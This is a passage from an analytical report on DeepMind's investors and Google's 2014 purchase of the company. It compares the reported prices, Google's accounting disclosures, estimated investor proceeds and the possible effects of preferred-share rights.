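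The ten months in 2011 are harder to explain. Suleyman was the company secretary then, but a secretary has no vote on the board. Hassabis was the only founder among three directors, so a casting vote would not have helped him if the other two had voted against him. DeepMind may have counted Gammon, its early angel investor, as on the founders' side. The founders may also have had a right to appoint more directors that they didn't use until December. The articles DeepMind filed in March 2011 should show any such right. If neither explanation is right, "always" was an exaggeration, and two outsiders could have outvoted Hassabis for most of 2011.

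## What the investors received when Google bought DeepMind

At $650 million, the price that best fits the evidence, each DeepMind share was worth $39.62. Founders Fund would then have received about $178 million and Musk $20 million. At the lowest reported price, $400 million, every investor would have received almost 40% less.

### The reported prices

The technology site Re/code broke the news on 26 January 2014 and put the price at $400 million. According to its report, quoted in Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014), Google confirmed the deal to Re/code but would not specify a price, and sources said that Larry Page had led the purchase himself, largely to acquire DeepMind's staff. Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014) pointed out that Re/code did not disclose where it got the $400 million figure. Netimperative's *Google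 buys UK artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gives £240 million, which is the same sum in pounds and so probably not independent evidence.

Higher figures appeared within a day. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) gave "more than $500m". The news agency AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, and Daily Research News used the same range. That range may combine the two figures already reported.

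Two London newspapers reported a price of £400 million, then about $660 million, in The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) and City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. A figure of $400 million was already in the news, so the newspapers may have printed a pound sign in place of a dollar sign. Later figures don't rule this out, because some of them look like conversions of the £400 million. In October 2014, Tobe's *Google adds to DeepMind, acquiring 2 UK startups* gave $643 million, which is exactly £400 million at $1.6075 to the pound, close to that month's rate. The $650 million in later histories could be the same sum, rounded.

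In an article in Pulse Nigeria, Business Insider converted "the reported $600 million" to £463 million, a figure that reflects the pound's fall in 2016. In January 2014, $600 million was worth about £360 million.

### How the two sides reached a price

The best evidence for the higher price is Mallaby's account of the negotiation, in an extract from his book published by the Wall Street Journal. Google began by valuing the staff at about $10 million for each of 30 to 40 scientists, or $300 million to $400 million in total. The counter-proposal was roughly twice that, about $600 million to $800 million. A final price of $650 million would be well above Google's first estimate and near the bottom of the counter-proposal. Re/code's $400 million matches the top of the first estimate, so its source may have known an early figure rather than the final one.

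Google's other purchases of research teams suggest that $10 million per person was an ordinary opening figure. It had paid $44 million for Hinton and two students, nearly $15 million each. Later in 2014 it bought two Oxford start-ups for an estimated $50 million, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Tobe, and hired their seven founders, which works out to about $7 million per founder. At $650 million, Google paid between $16 million and $22 million for each DeepMind scientist.

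Facebook also wanted the company, but it proposed to pay less for the shares and more in signing bonuses to staff. The investors would have received less even if Facebook had spent as much in total as Google. If a buyer moved $100 million from the share price to bonuses, Founders Fund would lose $27.4 million, Musk would lose $3.1 million, and Horizons would lose about $8.4 million if it held the stake that its reported investment implies. None of them would get bonuses, since they didn't work for the company. The founders would lose $30.7 million on their shares, but they would gain overall if their bonuses exceeded that. Researchers with few shares would gain almost the full amount of their bonuses.

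The proposal would therefore have benefited the staff at the investors' expense. The founders spared their investors that loss by selling to Google, though they may have had other reasons. Location probably didn't decide their choice of buyer, since both bidders wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, according to a report in The Information that Pulse Nigeria cites.

### The investors as a bargaining tool

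Suleyman told Google that DeepMind had billionaire backers and named Thiel, Musk and Chau, though the fortune behind Chau was Li's. The names helped because a company that can raise more money doesn't have to accept a low offer. In Mallaby's account, however, Suleyman later said that the backers "didn't really have our backs", so his threat to stay independent was partly a bluff.

His complaint is fair to Founders Fund if the firm did withdraw from the Series C, but harsh on Chau, who had reportedly supplied more than half of that round only months earlier. More money from the same investors might not have kept DeepMind independent, because Hassabis was tired of asking for it.

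Founders Fund could also have obstructed the sale. Under the Companies Act 2006, a buyer can force out the remaining shareholders only after it has secured 90% of the shares it offered to buy, and Founders Fund had more than a quarter. However, DeepMind's articles may have included a drag-along clause, which lets a majority compel everyone else to sell. In any case, Founders Fund had little reason to resist an offer worth several times the price of the latest round.

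### What Google's accounts allow

Google's securities filings don't give a price for DeepMind, but they put an upper limit on it. For the first three months of 2014, Google (2014) reported a total of about $483 million in cash for all its acquisitions except the thermostat maker Nest Labs. TechRadar's *Google points to Nest, other acquisitions as hurting first quarter earnings* lists DeepMind among that quarter's acquisitions. Unless Google recorded the deal in a different quarter, it recorded a price of no more than about $483 million for DeepMind, and less if the other companies cost much.

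Google did not make up the difference with its own shares. It broke the total down as follows:

$404 million goodwill + $50 million cash acquired + $33 million intangible assets − $4 million net liabilities = $483 million

Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays above the value of the assets it can identify, so a large amount is normal for a research company with no products. The items add up to the cash payment alone, so the recorded price includes no further payment in shares.

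Google's annual report for 2014 also supports this. It gave separate prices for Dropcam, a maker of home cameras ($517 million), and Skybox Imaging, a satellite company ($478 million), but included DeepMind, without naming it, in a group of smaller purchases worth $1,466 million. If Google had recorded $650 million for DeepMind, it would have been the year's second-largest acquisition, larger than either Dropcam or Skybox.

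The total could still have been $650 million, but only if Google recorded at least $167 million of it as something other than purchase price, probably staff pay. Under US accounting rules, if a seller would forfeit money by leaving the company, the buyer records that money as pay, even when the contract describes it as payment for shares.

The gap has two possible explanations, which imply different payouts for the investors. Google may have paid bonuses on top of a lower share price, in which case nobody received more than $29.44 a share. Or it may have paid $39.62 for every share but required the founders to stay before they were paid for theirs. The founders' shares were worth about $200 million at that price. Without them, the recorded price would be about $450 million, which is below the limit, and the investors would have received the full $39.62 a share.

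The second arrangement is somewhat more likely. Buyers of research teams often make the founders' money conditional on their staying, and Facebook's proposal was the one that favoured bonuses over shares. But the accounts fit a simple price of $400 million just as well, so the case for $650 million depends on Mallaby's interviews and the newspapers' figure of £400 million.

The $50 million of cash that Google acquired with DeepMind suggests that the large allotment of shares in December 2013 probably raised little money. DeepMind began 2013 with about $22 million and raised nearly $25 million by June. Another $24 million in December would have brought the total to about $71 million. To have no more than $50 million left, DeepMind would have had to spend at least $21 million in little more than a year, after losing only about $3 million in the previous fifteen months. This supports the view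 that the December shares went mainly to the founders and staff.

### Proceeds and multiples

The table divides three possible prices equally among the 16,406,358 shares. The results are proceeds before fees, tax and any money Google held back.

| Holder | At $400 million ($24.38 a share) | At $483 million ($29.44 a share) | At $650 million ($39.62 a share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | $109 million | $132 million | $178 million |
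| Horizons, if it held 1.37 million shares | $33 million | $40 million | $54 million |
| Deakin Enterprises | $30 million | $36 million | $48 million |
| Elon Musk | $12.3 million | $14.9 million | $20.0 million |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | $4.0 million | $4.8 million | $6.5 million |
| The Duke Endowment | $2.2 million | $2.7 million | $3.6 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | $320,000 | $386,000 | $520,000 |
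| Peter Dayan | $123,000 | $149,000 | $200,000 |

All of these sums are calculated, and the Deakin and Horizons rows may overlap. Pulse Nigeria gives about $164 million for Founders Fund, which is the same calculation with a purchase price of $600 million. City A.M. called both Founders Fund and Musk's trust "small investors", which is wrong about Founders Fund, the company's largest shareholder. It also named Nick D'Aloisio, then at Yahoo, as a shareholder, but the size of his stake is unknown.

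Investors' returns depended heavily on the round in which they invested. At a sale price of £400 million (about $650 million), each share fetched £24.38, about 43 times the Series A price and 7 times the Series B price. Series C investors made about 4 times their money, if they paid $9.90 a share. At a sale price of $400 million, the multiples fall to about 26 for Series A, 4 for Series B and 2.5 for Series C.

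The multiple of 43 overstates Founders Fund's return, because most of its money probably went in after Series A. If it owned the two largest Series A holdings and bought the rest of its shares in later rounds, it spent between $14 million and $16 million. It would then have made 11 to 13 times its money at a sale price of $650 million, or 7 to 8 times at $400 million. Chau would have earned a smaller multiple, but in less than a year.

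### Did every share receive the same amount?

Dividing the proceeds equally among the shares could be wrong if the preferred shares carried special rights. Venture investors usually have a liquidation preference, which lets them get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. In the common form, an investor can either take back the original price or convert to ordinary shares. Even at $400 million, shares from every round were worth at least twice their original price, so all the investors would have converted and the preference would not have changed the division.

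A participating preference would have mattered more, because it lets investors take their money back and then share in what remains. At $650 million, investors in the three rounds would first have taken back about $51 million, leaving about $36.50 for each share. Horizons' proceeds would have risen from $54 million to about $64 million. Founders Fund's proceeds would hardly have changed, since it paid much less per share on average.

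DeepMind's 2014 annual return lists only ordinary shares, so the preferred shares had converted by then. Hinton's holding suggests that the Series A shares, at least, converted one for one, because his number of shares multiplied by the Series A price is still a round sum. The extra 900,000 shares that appeared between December and the sale could mean that preferred shares from another round each converted into more than one ordinary share, but staff options are a simpler explanation.

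The return doesn't show what rights the shares had before they converted, and DeepMind had changed some of those rights in December 2013. It filed more shareholder resolutions with Companies House on 23, 27 and 31 January 2014, and adopted new articles that month. The changes may have removed the investors' preferences so that Google could pay one price for every share. They may also have limited how much the new December shares could receive. In the extreme case, if those shares received nothing, the other shares would have been worth about $46 each at a purchase price of $650 million. The resolutions and new articles should show which explanation is right.

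Suleyman and Swanson left the board on 24 January, according to Companies House, but the annual return dates the share transfers to 17 March, more than seven weeks later. The gap is probably due to stamp duty. A buyer of shares in a British company normally pays 0.5%, about £2 million on a price of £400 million, and the company cannot register the transfer until the tax office has stamped the form. Google probably took control and paid in January, and DeepMind updated its register in March. Google may also have held back part of the price for a year or more to cover claims against the sellers, as buyers often do. That would have delayed some of the investors' money, but reduced it only if a claim succeeded.

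Neither Horizons nor Banister appears to have said publicly how much they made. MacroPolo's *Horizons Ventures* lists DeepMind as the firm's notable exit (an investment it has sold) but gives no return. At a sale price of $650 million, each $100,000 Banister invested would have become about $4.3 million if he bought in Series A, $720,000 in Series B or $400,000 in Series C.
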